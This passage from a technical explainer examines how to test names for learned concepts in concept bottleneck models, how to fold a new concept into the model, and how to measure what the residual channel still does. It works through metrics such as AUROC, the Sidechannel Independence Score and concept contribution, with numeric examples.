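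The objection is weaker for the discovered concepts. They had no names during training, so training could not have rewarded the British-spelling concept for looking like British spelling. In that respect, its neat list of top tokens is better evidence than an equally neat list for a supervised concept. But training did not require the concept to have a single meaning, and Guide Labs chose which examples to describe.

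For both kinds of concept, the exact path covers only the last step of the computation. Most of the computation happens in the layers that produce h, which the paper does not claim to explain. Suppose the model writes "colour" because an earlier sentence mentioned Leeds. The split can show that a British-spelling concept raised the score, but not that the city's name activated that concept. Guide Labs uses integrated gradients to trace activations back to words in the prompt, which gives an estimate rather than an exact sum.

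## Testing whether a proposed name is right

Guide Labs labelled its discovered concepts by reading their top tokens, and HybridCBM's translator writes a phrase for any vector it receives. Both methods easily produce plausible names, so a name needs support from evidence that wasn't used to choose it. The table describes five tests that can provide this evidence, using the example of a learned vector named "white eye ring".

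| Test | Procedure | If the name is right | If the name is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind rating | People rate "white eye ring" beside near misses such as "white eyebrow", without knowing which name the method proposed | It clearly outscores the near misses | The near misses score about as well |
| Detection | People label fresh photographs for eye rings, and the researcher compares the labels with the vector's scores | Photographs with rings score higher, even within one species | Scores follow the species or the background |
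| Replacement | CLIP's text embedding of the name takes the vector's place | Most of the accuracy gain survives | Most of the gain disappears |
| Random words | Embeddings of random words take the vector's place | They add much less than the name | They add about as much as the name |
| Recovery | The researcher deletes a labelled concept before training, then runs the search | The search finds the concept and names it | The search returns something else |

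The recovery test evaluates a search method as a whole, while the other four evaluate a particular name.

### Rating a name against near misses

Guide Labs ran a blind rating study of the labels in Atlas, its library of supervised concepts. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains, a language model had written these labels, and it might have given fluent names to groups of text with no real theme. For each concept, Guide Labs listed the words with the highest lift in passages tagged with that concept:

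lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w).

A word that makes up 0.2% of those passages but only 0.01% of all text has a lift of 20.

In the first phase, nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts without the labels. They wrote their own name for each list they saw and rated from 1 to 5 how well the words formed a recognisable concept. Of the 303 responses, 55% gave a 4 or 5 and 17% a 1 or 2. In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted 34 of the lists. They didn't know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

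| Source of the name | Mean fit (1 to 5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (the Atlas label) | 3.98 | 205 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 | 402 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 | 205 |
| A neighbouring concept in the library's taxonomy | 2.08 | 205 |
| A deliberately generic phrase | 1.62 | 8 |

The Atlas labels passed, scoring 1.26 points above the closest wrong names and about half a point above the names people had written. Their lead over the human names was larger for lists that people had found coherent (more than 0.5 points) than for the least coherent ones (0.22). If the language model had produced good-sounding labels regardless of the evidence, its lead should not have depended on coherence in this way.

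All eight people rated the same 20 concepts, which account for 160 of the 205 sets of ratings, so the averages depend mostly on 20 of the library's more than 33,000 concepts. The study covered only supervised labels, not the names of discovered concepts. The raters compared names with words from tagged passages, so the result supports the library's labels but doesn't show that Steerling-8B's own vectors match them.

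The same design would work for a discovered concept such as British spelling. A researcher could collect fresh passages where the concept is most active, list their high-lift words, and have people rate the proposed name alongside the names of similar discovered concepts.

### Judges that accept too much

Language models often replace human raters, and the prompt they are given can make a test almost impossible to fail. HybridCBM's prompt, for example, allows "any form of relationship" with the photograph. Liu and colleagues show GPT-4o accepting "known as the black-browed albatross", although the bird dataset contains no such species. "Feathers" and "lives near water" would pass for almost any photograph of an albatross, whatever the vector responds to.

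A researcher can measure how lenient a judge is by mixing in names borrowed from other vectors. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of names known to be right and 40% of the borrowed ones. If it accepts 60% of the proposed names, the share p that is right satisfies

0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.6,

which gives p = 0.4. So only 40% of the names are right, though the judge accepted 60%. With a stricter judge that accepts only 5% of borrowed names, the same 60% would mean that about 65% are right. HybridCBM's image score of 46.2% has no such correction, so it can't tell us how many descriptions are right.

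Guide Labs also uses a language model to check whether the vectors of its supervised concepts match their labels. The model is given one label, a description and the vector's top tokens, and it rates the match from 1 to 5. Its instructions count abbreviations, parts of words and related terms as relevant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites the human study in support of this model judge, but the people in that study compared competing names. The judge could also compare names if it were given five labels and asked to choose the one that best fits the tokens. For photographs, a stricter prompt would require the judge to say whether the named property is visible and where.

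### Scoring the vector as a detector

For the detection test, people label new photographs for eye rings without seeing the vector's scores. They need a "can't tell" option for birds whose eyes are hidden. The sample should include random photographs as well as high-scoring ones, because a name can fit nearly all the high-scoring photographs and still be too broad, as "wet fur" was. The researcher then calculates the AUROC, which here is the chance that a photograph with a ring scores higher than one without.

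Existing labels may not be good enough to test a proposed name. Saralajew and colleagues point out that, with the bird dataset's usual species-level labels, a model that recognises the species can reach 100% concept accuracy by looking up the attributes. The dataset's original labels describe individual photographs, but each comes from a single crowdworker, and some workers marked body and tail attributes in photographs that show only the bird's head. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain of removes 45% of the labels but raises agreement with the species-level labels only from about 82% to 84%. Workers' uncertainty therefore explains little of the mismatch, and a serious test needs new labels, preferably from several people per photograph.

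A high AUROC can also hide a vector that only recognises species. Suppose a sample has 100 photographs of a species with eye rings and 100 of a species without. The ring is visible in 80 of the first group. The vector gives every photograph of the ringed species a score of 0.8 and every photograph of the other species 0.2. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

(100 + 0.5 × 20) / 120 = 0.92.

Within the ringed species, however, the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. The vector encodes the species, so the name "white eye ring" is wrong even though the overall AUROC is high.

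A further check is to cover the eye in a photograph, which should lower the score. Saralajew and colleagues covered the relevant body parts in images given to a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and the concept scores barely changed. They also cite a study in which the scores of the label-free bottleneck kept 87% to 90% of their value after the experimenters deleted the image region showing the concept. Forcing a model to score concepts from small patches did not solve the problem, because some scores for wings, bodies and tails came from patches showing the head.

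Even a vector that detects eye rings well may also contain other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures this extra information by training one linear classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's predicted concepts. If the second predicts the class better, the predicted concepts contain extra information. For a single vector, a researcher should first convert its scores to yes or no, because a graded score could legitimately reflect how wide or bright the ring is.

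### Replacing the vector with its name

Suppose a bird model reaches 70% accuracy with its named concepts and 78% with one learned vector added. To test "white eye ring" as a name for the vector, the researcher replaces the vector with CLIP's text embedding of that name and refits the classifier. Accuracy is 73%, compared with 72% for the embedding of a random word, such as "ledger". The name adds only 1 point more than the random word, so it would be misleading to attribute the vector's whole 8-point gain to eye rings.

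The 1-point gap could also be luck. The bird dataset has 5,794 test photographs. If exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1/5,794), or about 0.4 points, so a 1-point gap between these two words is probably real. But another random word might do better than "ledger". If random words add 2 points on average with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of them would add at least as much as "white eye ring". The researcher should therefore test many random words and report where the name ranks among them.

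A correct name can fail the replacement test because CLIP may place the phrase far from photographs that fit it. The labels from the detection test can help show whether the name is wrong or CLIP embeds it poorly. Within each species, the researcher averages the image vectors of birds with visible rings, subtracts the average for birds without them, and combines the differences into one direction. If this direction adds 7 points, eye rings account for most of the gain, and the name failed because of CLIP's embedding of the phrase. If it adds only 3, the learned vector must contain something besides eye rings.

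In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues train a small set of vectors to classify images, then replace each vector with the nearest unused phrase in a list written by GPT-3. A new linear classifier uses only CLIP's scores for those phrases, so the reported accuracy reflects the phrases, not the vectors. The table compares phrases chosen this way with phrases drawn at random from the same list.

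| Phrases | Birds, search (%) | Birds, random draw (%) | CIFAR-100, search (%) | CIFAR-100, random draw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.67 | 7.02 | 34.77 | 28.07 |
| 16 | 48.55 | 25.98 | 52.24 | 47.14 |
| 32 | 60.27 | 40.58 | 66.30 | 64.34 |

The learned vectors led to useful phrases, especially for the birds, but with 32 phrases on CIFAR-100, the search beat a random draw by only two points. The comparison also omits the vectors' accuracy before phrases replaced them, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost in the replacement.

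Some of that loss probably depends on training. Yan and colleagues used a penalty to keep the vectors in the region of CLIP's space that contains the phrases. With 32 bird phrases, the penalty raised accuracy from 55.88% to 60.27%, but with 8 or 16 phrases it made results slightly worse.

Phrases that help a model classify images may still describe those images incorrectly. When Yan and colleagues replaced the bird phrases with ones that GPT-3 had written for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday categories, bird accuracy with 32 phrases stayed at 60.41%. This could be because ImageNet includes many birds, so many of its phrases could describe the photographs correctly. It could also be because the search can find helpful directions in any long list. Running the search on a list of nonsense phrases would distinguish between these explanations.

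### What random words can do

On the birds, 512 random phrases matched GPT-3's, but 64 did not. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because the embeddings of random phrases are almost at right angles to one another. The image vectors in this version of CLIP have 512 dimensions, so 512 such embeddings preserve nearly all the information in them. On average, k random directions in a d-dimensional space preserve a share k/d of a vector's squared length, so 64 preserve an eighth of it.

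The replacement test is therefore more informative when the existing concept list is short, or when the number of concepts per class is limited. If the list already spans CLIP's space and the linear classifier is unrestricted, the learned vector, its name and a random word will all add almost nothing. Yan and colleagues found that meaning begins to matter in short lists, where phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" outperformed random words, even though such phrases overlap too much to preserve all the image information in a long list.

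Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested random text in a simpler classifier that needs no training. CLIP compares a photograph with a sentence for each class and picks the best match. An earlier method adds GPT-3's descriptions to these sentences, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", and averages the similarities. Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and strings, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m". They also swapped whole sets of descriptions between classes, and tried adding only a broad category, such as "bird" or "food".

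| Text added to the class name | Average over eight tasks (%) | Birds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.34 | 51.28 |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56 | 52.47 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 | 52.38 |
| GPT-3's descriptions of another class | 55.03 | 52.52 |
| A broad category, where one applied | 58.96 | 52.23 |

Random text helped as much as the correct descriptions, which suggests that most of the benefit came from averaging over several versions of the sentence. Meaning still had some effect, because descriptions of the wrong class lowered average accuracy below that of the plain class name, but for birds, swapping descriptions between species made no difference. Broad categories helped most where class names were vague. For satellite images with labels such as "industrial", adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86%.

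These results don't transfer directly to a concept bottleneck, because every sentence still contained the class name, while a bottleneck scores the concept by itself. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) removed the benefit of averaging over class names and selected descriptions using feedback from the image-text model. It found that the meaning of the descriptions helps if they are well selected. A random-word control should therefore be run for each name, since the success of random words in one experiment does not prove that the meaning of a name never matters.

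The model's design also affects how informative this control is. Random strings and Roman-law terms worked well in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* because the maps from image features to concept scores and from scores to classes were both linear, so together they amounted to a linear probe. With a nonlinear step added to the first map, random strings scored about 25 points lower than relevant concepts on ImageNet100, while the linear version showed no such drop. Part of the drop may occur because the scores for random strings are hard to learn, so a large gap does not by itself confirm that each relevant name is right.

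Another way to restrict random concepts is to arrange the bottleneck as a hierarchy, with separate concepts at each branching point. Wang and Paschke's hierarchical model reached 75% accuracy with random concepts on CIFAR-10, less than an ordinary bottleneck with the same number of concepts. Converting concept scores to yes or no may not restrict random concepts enough, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts held more information than expected about simple data such as handwritten digits.

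A filter can also spoil the control. The label-free method removes concepts whose scores it can't reproduce. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* had to switch this filter off before shuffling the concept scores, because it would have removed every concept. With the filter on, a researcher might compare a proposed name with an empty list and conclude that the name had passed easily.

### Deleting a concept and searching for it

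The recovery test is the most direct test of a search method because the answer is known. Marcou and colleagues used two datasets that already have shortened concept lists. The bird list keeps 22 of 112 attributes, covering the bill's shape, length and colour, the head and tail patterns, the breast colour and the wing shape. The animal list comes from AwA2, a set of 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, and keeps nine of 85 attributes: black, grey, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary.

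Marcou and colleagues measured accuracy and the effect of correcting concepts, but they did not check whether their residual had recovered any of the deleted attributes. They left the discovery of missing concepts to future work. The published evaluations of OpenCBM and Res-CBM did not include a deletion test either.

In experiments by Mahinpei and colleagues and by Sawada and Nakamura, the unnamed units did not reliably relearn withheld concepts. A model can stay accurate even when its unnamed units miss these concepts, so researchers should directly measure how well the units recover them.

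Whether a deletion test is fair depends on which concepts are deleted. The short animal list keeps "hairless" but omits "furry", so a search could recover "furry" by reversing "hairless". The bird list keeps breast colour but omits underparts colour, and the two often match. A fair test would delete all the closely related attributes together. It would also confirm that the deletion lowers the accuracy of a classifier trained on the true labels of the remaining concepts. If accuracy doesn't fall, the deleted concepts were redundant, and a search for useful concepts shouldn't be expected to find them.

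A researcher can score recovery by comparing each new vector's scores with the deleted labels on held-out photographs, then separately checking whether its name matches the deleted concept, since a vector might detect white bellies perfectly and still receive the name "snow". With 30 new vectors and the 90 deleted bird attributes, there are 2,700 pairs, so a threshold that unrelated pairs pass 1% of the time would produce about 27 false matches. Repeating the comparison with 30 random directions shows how many matches to expect by chance.

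The researcher should also run the search with none of the 112 bird attributes deleted. Any "missing concept" it finds is then either a false alarm or a way of compensating for badly predicted attributes.

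## Adding the concept and measuring what the residual still does

Once a name has passed these tests, a researcher can add the concept to the bottleneck. If the model scores concepts with CLIP, the researcher adds the text embedding of the name as a new row in the matrix W. If the detection test showed that CLIP embeds the phrase poorly, the new row can instead be the direction averaged from labelled photographs. If the model learned its concepts from labels, the new concept needs labels and a detector trained on them.

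The researcher then scores every training image on the new concept, refits the classifier on the longer list of concepts, trains a new residual, rechecks the old ones and tries some interventions.

### Refitting the class weights

The researcher can refit all the class weights or only those of the new concept. Keeping the old weights leaves existing explanations unchanged, but it understates the new concept's contribution if that concept overlaps with an old one.

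In the earlier example, 80% of short-billed birds and 20% of the others had a white eye ring. If half of all birds have short bills, the two properties have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose the ideal total for a species is the sum of the two concept scores, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Fit | Weight of "short bill" | Weight of "white eye ring" | Variance left over |
|---|---|---|---|
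| Before the addition | 1.6 | – | 20% |
| Only the new weight fitted | 1.6 | 0.64 | 7% |
| Both weights fitted | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The bill's original weight of 1.6 is too large because it includes part of the ring's effect. If it stays at 1.6, the best weight for the ring is only 0.64. A residual trained next would then pick up the remaining 7%, even though the two named concepts account for everything.

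In *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained RetroCBM on successive groups of classes, each with its own new concepts. They compared freezing the weights of earlier classes with refitting them on the longer concept list. Refitting raised accuracy on the earlier classes by 8 to 19 points in all nine settings, which covered birds, aircraft and CIFAR-100.

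Some of that gain comes from rebalancing the old classes against the new ones. To isolate the effect of the concepts, Ji and colleagues ran another comparison in which they refitted the weights in both arms but let the old classes use later concepts in only one. Access to the later concepts added 7.4 points on the birds and 6.6 on the aircraft. A concept introduced for one class can therefore help with others, which is a good reason to refit the weights of every class.

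The residual also needs retraining. The old one learned to correct the errors the model made with the shorter concept list, so it may already raise a species' total when it detects an eye ring. If it does and the researcher keeps it, the model will count the ring twice. In the post-hoc hybrid, the researcher can avoid this by refitting the concept classifier, freezing it, and fitting a new residual classifier from scratch. The new residual should have the same size and training settings as the old one, so that any change in its use comes from the added concept.

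### When the old images are no longer available

Refitting is simple if the researcher still has the training images, but they may have had to delete them because of privacy rules or storage limits. Further training on new images alone can then damage what the model learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting). *Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called CONCIL to prevent this.

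CONCIL trains an image network on the first batch of data and then freezes it. It learns the concepts by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. If Zᵢ holds the image features from phase i and Cᵢ holds the concept labels, the weights are

W = (Σ ZᵢᵀZᵢ + λI)⁻¹ Σ ZᵢᵀCᵢ.

Each new phase only adds a term to each sum. The method can therefore discard the images and keep just the current weights and the inverse matrix, which Lai and colleagues call R. When new images Z arrive, it updates the old concepts and computes weights for the new ones as follows:

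- Old concepts: W_old + R·Zᵀ(C_old − Z·W_old)
- New concepts: R·Zᵀ·C_new

The old weights change only in response to errors on the new images. A similar regression updates the classifier.

The model starts with half the classes and half the concepts, and later phases add the rest. The baseline is an ordinary CBM that continues training on each new batch without protection against forgetting.

| Measure | Method | Birds, phase 2 (%) | Birds, phase 9 (%) | Animals, phase 2 (%) | Animals, phase 9 (%) |
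|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | Ordinary training | 73.6 | 65.0 | 92.6 | 74.9 |
| Concept accuracy | CONCIL | 82.3 | 82.0 | 97.1 | 97.0 |
| Class accuracy | Ordinary training | 61.2 | 15.1 | 76.0 | 17.9 |
| Class accuracy | CONCIL | 62.9 | 60.4 | 87.4 | 85.5 |

CONCIL prevents most of the forgetting, although a baseline with no protection is easy to beat. Its step-by-step updates give the same concept weights as a single fit to all the data, a property Lai and colleagues call "absolute knowledge memory". But for a new concept such as an eye ring, that single fit treats the missing labels on earlier images as zeros, so it learns that none of the earlier birds had one.

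For example, suppose one image feature equals 1 for birds with an eye ring and 0 for the rest. The earlier phases contained 300 birds with eye rings that were not labelled for this concept, and the new phase has 100 that are. Without a penalty, the weight is 100/400 = 0.25, so a bird with a clear eye ring scores 0.25 instead of 1.

CONCIL also makes the classifier harder to interpret. It turns the concept scores into 25,000 random nonlinear combinations before predicting the class, so a class no longer has one weight per concept. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the added layers could make the model less transparent. The method has no residual channel and always adds new concepts together with new classes, so the experiments do not test moving a concept out of a residual.

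RetroCBM avoids the false zeros by storing averages that allow it to score old images on phrases chosen later. Let z be an image's features from the model's own frozen network, u its embedding from a vision-language model, and e the text embedding of a phrase. The image's reference score for the phrase is e·u. Before discarding the images, the method stores the averages S_zz of z·zᵀ and S_zu of z·uᵀ. The weights for any later phrase are then

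w = (S_zz + λI)⁻¹ S_zu·e.

The product S_zu·e is the average over images of each image's features multiplied by its score for the phrase, and the regression needs no other information about those scores. Ji and colleagues checked the result against a fit on all the original images, and the two agreed up to rounding error.

This improves the new concepts, but they may still be poor, because an exact refit can't correct a bad match between a phrase and the images. Ji and colleagues compared new colour concepts with human labels on the birds. Including the stored averages raised the AUROC within a species from 49.0% to 53.2%, where 50% is chance. The improved concepts therefore barely distinguished photographs of a species that showed the colour from those that didn't, although they still helped the model recognise species.

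### Rechecking the old concepts and trying interventions

In a model with fixed CLIP embeddings, adding a row to W can't change the scores of existing concepts, only their weights. If adding the concept involved training the image network, those scores can change too. The researcher should then measure the accuracy of each old concept on the same held-out labels before and after, because an average can hide a large drop in one concept. If one of 112 bird attributes falls from 90% accuracy to 50%, the average falls by less than 0.4 points.

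A useless detector can also have high accuracy. If 20% of photographs show an attribute, a detector that always predicts "absent" is right 80% of the time. Precision and recall, or the AUROC within each species, reveal this problem.

Interventions test whether the new concept affects predictions in the right way. In RetroCBM, a late concept called "yellow crown" helped the model recognise a prothonotary warbler by adding 1.82 points to that species' lead over the hooded warbler. But the concept scored even higher on a photograph of a hooded warbler, where it added 1.92 points in favour of the wrong species. Male hooded warblers have a yellow face framed by a black hood, so the concept may respond to yellow anywhere on the head. Setting the concept's score to "absent" for male hooded warblers would show how many errors it causes.

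If the residual still detects the concept, correcting the concept by hand can fail to fix the prediction. Suppose a photograph shows a bird without an eye ring, but the model detects one and scores the wrong species 3 points above the right one. The named concept adds 2 points to this lead, the residual's detection of a ring adds 1.5, and other evidence subtracts 0.5. A person who sets the concept to "absent" removes 2 points, which leaves the wrong species ahead by 1. Without the residual's 1.5 points, the same correction would have put the right species ahead by 0.5.

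Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections while its side channel still carries a lot of information about the task. The researcher therefore has to measure directly how much the model uses the residual.

### Measures of what remains

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of residual vectors | Count the unnamed vectors still in the model | One vector may matter more than ten others |
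| Size of the leftover weights | Take the squared length of the part of the class weights that the phrases can't reproduce | A small leftover can decide close predictions |
| Accuracy lost | Subtract accuracy without the residual from accuracy with it | Corrections and new errors cancel out |
| Agreement | Count the predictions that stay the same without the residual | It ignores effects too small to change the predicted class |
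| Share of the output score | Divide the concepts' contribution by the total contribution | Opposing contributions inflate it |

The number of vectors and the size of the leftover weights describe the model's parts, while the other measures depend on its behaviour on actual inputs. Accuracy is the most familiar of these, but it can understate how much the residual affects predictions. Suppose that, in 1,000 photographs, the residual corrects 60 predictions, makes 50 correct ones wrong, and changes 40 from one wrong species to another. It has changed 150 predictions, but accuracy rises by only one percentage point.

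Agreement counts all 150. Debot and Marra proposed this measure in October 2025 as the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS), the share of inputs for which the model predicts the same class with and without information from its side channel. In this example, the SIS is 85%. If two versions of a model differ in accuracy by some number of points, their predictions must differ on at least that percentage of inputs, so an accuracy gap of 8 points means the SIS can be at most 92%.

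To calculate the score, one replaces the residual channel's output with a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. Setting the output to zero can give a different result. If the channel adds 2 points to the same species for every photograph, its output carries no information about the image. Replacing that output with its average changes no predictions, but setting it to zero could change many.

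Measuring the score accurately also requires enough test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the score measured on n independent images is wrong by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Debot and Marra give a 95% interval of ±2 points for 1,000 images, but their formula gives ±4.3 points. Getting to ±2 points would take about 4,600 images. The 5,794 test photographs of birds are enough for ±1.8 points.

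### What the agreement scores show

Debot and Marra tested five types of side-channel model on celebrity faces and on pairs of handwritten digits, where the task was to predict their sum. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when flexible models were used on the digit task, where the concepts identify both digits and the side channel is unnecessary.

They then added a training penalty for differences between the predictions with and without side-channel information. In a linear model that predicted whether a celebrity looked young, the penalty moved most of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The flexible models kept high accuracy on the digit sums without depending on the side channel.

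The same penalty didn't help models that mapped the concepts to the sum linearly. They were accurate only when they depended on the side channel. The linear map limited them, not the concept list, as in the example of a label that depends on exactly one of two concepts being present.

Debot and Marra also found that switching the channel off at random during training, as CREAM does, raised the SIS as long as accuracy didn't suffer. Training the concept part to predict by itself, as Res-CBM does, raised it only slightly. So even when a concept classifier works alone, the residual can still change many predictions.

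The training penalty can raise the SIS even when no new concept is added, so a before-and-after comparison meant to measure discovery should use the same penalty both times. The score also has to appear alongside accuracy, since a model that gives the same answer to every input would have a perfect SIS.

The completeness score, an older measure, divides the information that the concepts provide about the label by the information that the concepts and the input provide together. It doesn't measure whether the classifier uses the concepts. If the concepts contain everything relevant, but the classifier ignores them and uses one unnamed unit in the residual that encodes the same information, the score is still 1. Adding "white eye ring" could therefore raise the completeness score while the residual goes on detecting rings. Only a rise in the SIS would show that the model had become less dependent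 on the residual.

### The share of the output score

Steerling-8B allows a more detailed calculation because its output scores split exactly into contributions from supervised concepts, discovered concepts and a remainder ε. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines concept contribution for a token y as

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|),

averaged over predictions on held-out text. If the supervised concepts add 6 to a token's score, the discovered ones add 3 and the remainder adds 1, the concept contribution is 0.9.

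The figure rose from 0.62 to 0.85 during the main training run. It was 0.876 after the next training stage, in which Guide Labs switched off the remainder more often. The figure also rose with computing power in smaller models, but those results don't establish where it would level off. A curve based on computing power alone levels off at 1.0 and predicts 0.915 for Steerling-8B, while one based on model size and training data levels off at 0.864 and predicts 0.844. The actual figure lies between the two predictions, so it is unclear whether larger models would ever stop needing the remainder.

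Removing the remainder raises concept contribution to 1.0 by construction, but it also lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 0.36 to 0.31. Each question has four possible endings, so random guessing would score 0.25. The model therefore lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. This shows that a model can reach a perfect concept contribution even when its predictions are worse and its concepts are no better.

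The absolute values in the formula can also make the concept contribution misleadingly high. Suppose the supervised concepts add 10 to a token's score, the discovered concepts subtract 10, and the remainder adds 1. The concept contribution is 20/21, or about 0.95, even though the concepts cancel out and the remainder supplies the whole net score.

The formula can mislead even when no contributions cancel, because a prediction depends on the differences between tokens. If the concepts add 10 to both "colour" and "color", and the remainder adds 1 only to "colour", the concept contribution for "colour" is 10/11, or 0.91, yet the remainder alone determines which spelling scores higher. It would be more informative to report the signed contributions to the gap between the top two tokens, then check whether the prediction changes when the remainder is turned off.

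Concept contribution also doesn't measure the most important step here, naming an unnamed concept, because the formula counts supervised and discovered concepts alike. If Guide Labs moved British spelling from the discovered set to the supervised one and British spelling's contribution stayed the same, the total would typically stay the same too. To track progress in naming, the numerator should include only the supervised part.

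### Why a shrinking leftover proves little

OpenCBM provides a good test of whether the size of the leftover weights is a useful measure. Tan and colleagues took random samples of phrases from the LaBo list of 10,000 and used them to reproduce the weights of their trained bird classifier. They report the squared error of the reproduction and the accuracy of the resulting phrase-only model.

| Share of the list | Phrases | Accuracy (%) | Error | Error expected from random directions |
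|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 44.1 | 287.67 | 287.67 (set equal) |
| 6% | 600 | 61.1 | 232.67 | 232.8 |
| 8% | 800 | 64.0 | 138.1 | 123.0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 80.3 | 68.1 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 82.94 | 32.35 | 0 |

With 2,000 phrases, the model comes within 0.4 points of the original classifier's 83.3%. Much of this close match is due to the number of dimensions, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the phrases describe what the classifier uses.

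Tan and colleagues used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, whose vectors have 1,024 dimensions. On average, k random directions would therefore leave 1 − k/1,024 of the squared length. The last column shows this share, scaled to match the error for 500 phrases. From 500 to 600 phrases, the error falls almost exactly as it would with random directions. With longer lists, the error is higher than it would be with random directions because phrases about birds overlap.

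By the same reasoning, 2,000 phrases should leave no error if 1,024 of them are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The reported error of 32.35 probably arose either because the sample repeats so many phrases that it doesn't span the space, or because the fitting procedure stopped early or ignored directions in which the phrases hardly differ. Computing the rank of the phrase matrix, which is the number of linearly independent phrases in it, would help to tell these explanations apart.

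The table also shows that the size of the leftover is a poor guide to its effect. Going from 500 phrases to 600 cut the error by 19% and raised accuracy by 17 points. Going from 600 to 800 cut the error by 41% but raised accuracy by only three points. Some of this unevenness may come from the random samples.

Even a leftover of exactly zero doesn't show that the phrases are right. In the earlier three-dimensional example, a species had the weights v = (2, 1.5, 0.5), and the known phrase was t₁ = (1, 0, 0). Suppose that a = (0, 1, 0) is the true missing concept, but the candidate list contains only the wrong words b = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and c = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Fitting all three coefficients together gives

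v = 0.5·t₁ + 0.625·b + 1.875·c.

The fit is perfect although the true concept is absent. Replacing c with a also gives a perfect fit, but the coefficient of t₁ is then 2 instead of 0.5. The two explanations therefore assign different importance to t₁, which was already in the model, and we can't tell from the size of the leftover which is right.

This happens because combinations of any 1,024 linearly independent phrase vectors can reproduce every vector in CLIP's space, just as any three independent vectors can in three dimensions. The leftover is therefore informative only for lists much shorter than 1,024 phrases, and even then only when compared with the leftover for random words.

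### How few residual vectors are enough

Counting the residual vectors has a similar problem, but the limit is often much lower because K − 1 residual vectors can express any linear classifier for K classes.

To see why, suppose three classes have weight vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃, so an image with features f receives the totals v₁·f, v₂·f and v₃·f. Subtracting v₃ from each vector lowers every total by v₃·f, which leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. The third class now has a total of zero, and only two vectors remain, v₁ − v₃ and v₂ − v₃. If the named concepts already contribute to the totals, these two vectors can express whatever correction is still needed.

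Shang and colleagues gave Res-CBM ten residual vectors on CIFAR-10, one more than it needed to match a linear probe, so a drop from ten vectors to nine would not mean that the residual could do less. The levelling-off at about 15 vectors in their test with the label-free bottleneck probably reflects how well the vectors trained rather than how many concepts were missing.

The count is more informative on tasks with many classes. Res-CBM's 15 vectors for CIFAR-100 and 30 for the bird dataset are too few to express every linear classifier, so they have to capture differences that several classes share.

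HybridCBM's bird model has 2,000 vectors, half of them learned, in a space of 768 dimensions, so a linear classifier could do without at least 1,232 of them. Removing several hundred learned vectors might therefore leave accuracy unchanged after refitting, but this wouldn't show that named concepts had replaced them. HybridCBM's sparse classifier can't combine vectors freely, so they are less redundant in practice, but the number of learned vectors is still a poor measure of what the residual does.

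### A rule for stopping

The decision to stop should therefore depend on predictions, not on the number or size of the leftover vectors. A workable rule is as follows:

1. Before the search, set aside validation images and choose a target for agreement and a smallest useful gain in accuracy. For example, the model might have to make the same prediction without its residual on 95% of images, and each new concept might have to add at least 0.5 points.
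2. In each round, add the best candidate that has passed the naming tests. Refit all the class weights, retrain the residual with the same settings, and recheck the old concepts.
3. Keep the concept if it raises the accuracy of the concepts alone by at least the chosen amount more than random words do. Otherwise, remove it and restore the previous model.
4. Stop when agreement reaches the target and the concepts alone are nearly as accurate as the linear probe. Also stop after several rounds in a row without a concept worth keeping.
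5. Measure accuracy and agreement once more on test images that played no part in the search.

The figures of 95% and 0.5 points are only examples. A medical model might need a stricter target, and a small validation set can't reliably detect a gain of half a point. The concepts are compared with the linear probe as well as the hybrid because the hybrid may itself have lost accuracy. The final measurement needs fresh images because repeated choices on the same validation set favour concepts that did well there by luck.

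If the search stopped because the model reached both targets, the researcher can delete the residual and keep a model that uses only named concepts. The researcher can also do this if the search stopped because the residual still changes many predictions but doesn't improve accuracy.

If the residual improves accuracy and no candidate concept passes the tests, the researcher should try better concept detectors and a more flexible classifier before concluding that a concept is missing.

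If neither helps, the residual can stay, but the model should flag each prediction that would change without it. At 85% agreement, that would be about one prediction in seven, and the named concepts do not adequately explain those predictions.
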